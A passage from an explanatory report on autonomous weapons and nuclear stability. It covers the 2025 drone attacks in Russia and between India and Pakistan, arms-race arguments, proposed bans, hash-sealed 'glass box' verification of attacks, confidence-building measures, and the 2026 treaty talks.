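Submarines are even harder to track, because underwater drones have little room for batteries and communicating through seawater is difficult. Horowitz thinks that watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a huge number of sensors. Better software would not solve these problems without better batteries and smaller electronics, though he accepts that the danger would grow if all three advanced faster than most experts expect. AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of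 Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that AI could make military deception more effective.

These replies are convincing about whether a disarming strike would succeed, but less so against Altmann and Sauer, who had already granted that an attacker might have little confidence in one. Their argument depends on what the threatened government believes, and a government that imagines the worst case may not be reassured by calculations about batteries. Horowitz himself warns that tracking an enemy's submarines might seem tactically attractive but still cause instability by undermining that enemy's confidence.

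Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces, because they need its speed less and have more to lose from its errors. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate. He calls this an empirical question that the coming years should help to answer. If he is right, Altmann and Sauer's concern applies mainly to the weaker nuclear powers. Swarms that threatened a small arsenal could push its owner to automate warning or launch, which would make a false alarm more dangerous for everyone.

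### Two cases from 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases, some as far away as Siberia, with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled near the runways in trucks. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20. The aircraft hit included long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The drones were at most partly autonomous. Human pilots flew them remotely over mobile phone networks, and Ukraine's security service said that software took over on some drones that lost their signal.

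Russia responded with heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities but did not use nuclear weapons. It had already been bombing those cities for more than three years, so nobody can tell how much of the later bombing was a response.

The attack supports Altmann and Sauer on one important point, because cheap drones destroyed part of a nuclear force deep inside Russia. But bombers parked in the open are the easiest targets in such a force, and Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were untouched. Russia's restraint fits Horowitz's view that a secure second-strike capability has a calming effect. It is a weak test of that view, though, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear first strike would follow. An identical raid by the United States could have raised that fear.

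The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, came closer to the crisis that Altmann and Sauer describe. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May. Over the next few days each country sent large numbers of drones against the other. Most were remotely piloted or followed set routes. India also used the Harop, an Israeli-made loitering weapon that can find and dive into a radar by itself or attack a target that an operator picks. It is unclear how often Indian crews let the software choose the target.

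By 10 May the two countries were firing missiles at each other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire the same day. The fighting had begun with air and missile strikes, not drones, and the drones used later were not reacting to each other at machine speed. They may have given both governments a way to hit back without risking pilots, as Lin-Greenberg's work would suggest, or they may have kept the exchange going until the missile attacks on the bases. The order of events fits both readings.

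## Are the major powers racing to build these weapons, and would a ban stop them?

Two swarms can trigger each other only if both sides have them, so the danger depends on how easily autonomous weapons spread. Altmann and Sauer expect them to spread far more easily than nuclear weapons did. A nuclear programme needs ore, centrifuges and high-speed fuses, which gives other governments several places to detect or block it. The parts of an autonomous weapon are mostly civilian goods. Lidar, for example, the laser sensor used in self-driving cars, had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017.

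A weapon's autonomy comes mostly from software, which a rival that steals the code can copy at no cost. A country that already builds remotely piloted armed drones is therefore close to building autonomous ones. Altmann and Sauer wrote that making such a drone fire at whatever a simple pattern-recognition program picks out was "already doable". A poorer state or an armed group could settle for this crude version, but a professional military needs much more, because its weapons have to comply with the laws of war and beat a capable enemy.

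Altmann and Sauer counted two countries with armed drones in 2001 and ten in 2016. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, put the number at around 40. These counts may not be comparable, because a looser version of the earlier list, which included development programmes, already had some 28 countries in 2017. If they are comparable, the number doubled about every six and a half years before 2016 and every four years after. All these figures are for remotely piloted drones, so they show how many countries might be able to build autonomous weapons, not how many have them.

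### The fear of a less cautious rival

Cheap parts make it possible for states to build autonomous weapons, and competition may push even cautious states to do so. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, but that it might face a rival more willing to do so and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer report that Work expected the handover to machines to happen inexorably. The words they quote are more tentative, since he also said that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the problem.

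Two rivals may both automate their attacks even though each would be better off if neither did. Suppose, using invented scores, that each gets 3 if both keep humans in charge of every attack and 2 if both automate. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each side does better by automating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. A treaty could keep both at 3, but only if each can tell whether the other is cheating.

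### What states have fielded

Most of the drones in use are still under remote control. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reported that Ukraine and Russia had both fielded more than a million. Because each side jams the other's radio links, both have added software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot picks a target, such as a truck, and the drone keeps following it after the signal drops. The company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this kind under a Pentagon contract. By the Pentagon's definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

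There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. A United Nations report in 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 had "hunted down" retreating soldiers in Libya. Kallenborn notes that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied this but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, searches for and selects targets by itself. That would make it a fully autonomous weapon, but the claim comes from a country at war with Russia.

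In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years to counter China's larger forces. It is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. The target date for the command to start operating is 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026. The command covers drones in general, so its name does not necessarily mean that they will pick their own targets. China paraded new uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones in Beijing in September 2025, but did not reveal how much they can do without an operator.

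Experts disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist. Altmann said in 2024 that weapons which search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine. Thomas Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), called some loitering weapons already in service "virtually indistinguishable" from lethal autonomous ones. Shugart's examples include Israel's Harpy, which finds targets by their electronic emissions.

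### Scharre's objection

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military competition in AI was real but was not an arms race. Scharre used a definition from Michael Wallace, who studied arms races in the 1970s. By that definition, two comparable rivals are in an arms race if each pushes the other into abnormal growth in military spending, above 10% a year when 4 or 5% is usual. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

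That figure is now old, and the test suits battleships better than cheap drones. At $500 each, a million drones would cost $500 million, less than 0.1% of the budget Scharre was using. Two rivals could each add a million a year while barely changing their total spending. Altmann and Sauer use a different test, which is whether one side's deployment provokes a larger one by the other.

Scharre saw two dangers in the competition. One was an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates to keep up until people lose control of the fighting. The other was that militaries afraid of falling behind would skimp on testing. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. If a military skimped on testing a swarm's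 software in the same way, a false trigger would be more likely.

So far the record fits Scharre's reading better. Remotely piloted drones have spread very quickly, and both the United States and China are building more uncrewed weapons of many kinds. But there is little public evidence that rivals are answering each other with ever more weapons that choose their own targets. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the race in speed is much the same process Altmann and Sauer describe.

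Both accounts treat speed as the main reason for autonomy, but in Ukraine jamming has also been a major reason. Altmann and Sauer mention that a weapon without a radio link is safe from disruption, but call its faster reactions "much more" important. Shugart expects jamming to push the United States and China towards autonomy too. This makes a ban less likely to work, because a military whose rival promises to keep humans in charge no longer needs to match the rival's speed, but still has a reason to automate if the rival can jam its radio links.

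### A ban on a practice

Altmann and Sauer want a binding treaty that prohibits the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The treaty would not ban AI or robotics themselves, since banning technologies with so many civilian uses would be futile and harmful. Their model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which protects soldiers' eyes while leaving lasers legal for other purposes. They thought industry would welcome a ban, and cited an open letter from 116 leaders of AI and robotics companies, but in February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

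Altmann and Sauer consider three alternatives to a ban and reject them all. A moratorium would be too easy to break, because so much of the technology is civilian. A voluntary code of conduct, with stricter legal reviews of new weapons, would do nothing for stability. Few states carry out such reviews, and none has to share the results. The third alternative is for the leading powers to agree to keep their swarms apart, or to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. Altmann and Sauer think those powers would refuse because they would have to give up too much military capability.

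The first and last of these objections also count against a ban. A state could break a ban with the same civilian technology it would use to break a moratorium. And if the United States would not agree to keep its swarms away from China's because it would lose too much, it would lose even more by giving them up. Altmann and Sauer's best answer is that states would get more in return from a ban. It would also remove their rivals' weapons, deal with the legal and ethical problems, and perhaps lead governments to pay for proper inspections.

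Altmann and Sauer (2017) propose prohibiting deployment and use, and say in a note that there are valid arguments for also prohibiting development and testing. Gubrud and Altmann had included both in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They also argued that a state would struggle to hide a serious programme, because a militarily useful autonomous weapon needs large-scale testing. But detecting such tests would not show a violation if the ban covered only deployment and use.

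### How a glass box would work

An autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and the difference may be a single setting in the software. No military would let foreigners read its code, and it could change the code back minutes after they left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking each attack afterwards, and Altmann updated the scheme in 2024. It works as follows:

1. An operator selects a target and gives the order to fire. The console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
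2. A tamper-proof device called a glass box, because its design is public, runs this record through a hash function. This is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. The box stores the code with the time of the order.
3. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the console's code over the radio link, which shows that the two were in contact.
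4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes. The state keeps the full records.
5. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for the records of a particular attack and runs them through the same function. If the codes match, nobody has altered the records. The order must also have come before the shot.

The code acts as a seal because changing even one bit of the record produces a different code. A common standard, SHA-256, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, so a state could not find a doctored record with the right code by trial and error. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the record, so an enemy who obtained the code would learn very little.

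Inspectors could check a random sample of attacks instead of every one. If a state let software order 1 in every 100 attacks, a random sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. Inspectors could also investigate suspicious cases, such as a reaction too fast for a person.

The seal proves only that a record hasn't changed, not that it was true to begin with. A state might feed the console staged pictures, or have an operator press the button for every target the computer suggests. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove which person gave a command. They would also require commanders to judge targets without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of someone's hands can't show whether that person did so. A state could also attack with unregistered weapons that carry no box.

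Drones that blow up on impact are an even bigger problem because they destroy their own glass box. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both codes. There would then be no independent second record. The record would also have a gap once jamming cut the link, which is when the drone's software takes over. Altmann says that these weapons need separate rules and that researchers still have to study ways of cheating systematically.

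The delay matters most for crisis stability. When two fleets meet in a narrow strait, each needs to know right then whether the other's swarm is under human control, and an inspection the next year would come too late. Gubrud and Altmann thought their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic targets, but wrote that "issues of strategic concern" might need stronger ones. The scheme is therefore better at exposing unlawful attacks than at preventing the kind of encounter the *Survival* article is about, in which fighting escalates out of control.

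Investigators could gather some evidence without the accused state's cooperation. Kallenborn suggests examining drone wreckage. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly operated autonomously, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Hundreds of drones adapting together would also suggest autonomy, since people could hardly control so many at once. But investigators may learn little from the wreckage if military drones encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

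A treaty can work without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though neither ban has compliance measures. However, AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, found that nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight, and warned that nothing slows the collapse of such agreements as trust declines. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to sustain than the ban on blinding lasers, because a military that expects to lose without autonomous weapons has much more reason to cheat.

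### Rules for encounters

Horowitz and Scharre proposed a more modest remedy, confidence-building measures, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). These are agreements to share information or follow rules of conduct, meant to prevent incidents without banning a weapon. Their main example is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. States would agree on how their autonomous systems behave near each other, give notice of deployments in disputed areas and perhaps set up a hotline. Rivals can observe whether a drone follows rules of behaviour, even though inspectors can't see its code.

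One of Altmann and Sauer's suggestions is that every state program its systems to fire only if fired upon. If all the systems worked perfectly, no swarm would start a fight. But the rule would not help if a swarm's software mistook sun glint for a rocket flame, because it would treat its own first shot as return fire.

Shugart worked out such measures in more detail for the United States and China, and sorted them by what each side could verify. A rival can often see where a drone is, how it moves, what lights it shows and sometimes whether it is armed. The rival can't readily tell whether the drone is autonomous or what would make it open fire. Those hidden facts matter most in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, but distance matters too and is easier to observe. A rule that kept armed swarms 10 kilometres apart would give commanders minutes instead of seconds to react, though small drones could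 still get through undetected.

Past agreements of this kind have helped, but not reliably. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement made collisions rarer and less serious, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border, but their troops still fought there in 2020. Shugart suggests the border agreement may have saved lives, because the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of guns.

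Shugart tried out the proposals in a tabletop exercise (a discussion-based wargame) set in a hypothetical crisis. The report concludes that such measures may be of limited use in a full-blown crisis between the United States and China, because either side might set them aside rather than give up uncrewed systems, which would let it act without risking lives. Shugart's draft terms let either side suspend everything except a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. The measures would be most useful earlier, by making a crisis less likely.

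Altmann and Sauer's objection that a deal would require leading powers to give up too much capability is weak when applied to measures this limited. They could argue more convincingly that states could easily abandon measures that are this easy to accept. Shugart thinks the large-scale deployment of lethal autonomous weapons at sea and in the air is probably inevitable, and so prefers to manage it. The two approaches can be combined. Altmann suggests that, before any treaty exists, states could voluntarily start using sealed attack records, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

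### From a ban to human control

In later work Sauer has focused less on banning a class of weapon and more on what people must do when a weapon selects and attacks a target. The amount of human control could vary with the situation, so a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles would need less than a drone searching a town. This approach avoids having to draw a line between automatic and autonomous weapons. Sauer accepts that regulation will be difficult, partly because militaries value autonomy and relations between the great powers are poor, but still considers it necessary and feasible.

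Diplomats have also moved towards regulation, but slowly. In April 2017, 19 governments supported a ban, and Pakistan was the only one of them on Altmann and Sauer's list of countries with armed drones. Halfway through a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a binding instrument could allow some autonomous weapons under conditions. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

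On 21 November the convention's 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most had wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The mandate doesn't settle whether the instrument will be legally binding, so states could still adopt a binding protocol or something weaker.

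The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said that the talks should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate. That test could rule out a drone that hunts people in a city. A swarm that attacks only warships might pass it easily, although Altmann and Sauer are most afraid of two such swarms facing each other.
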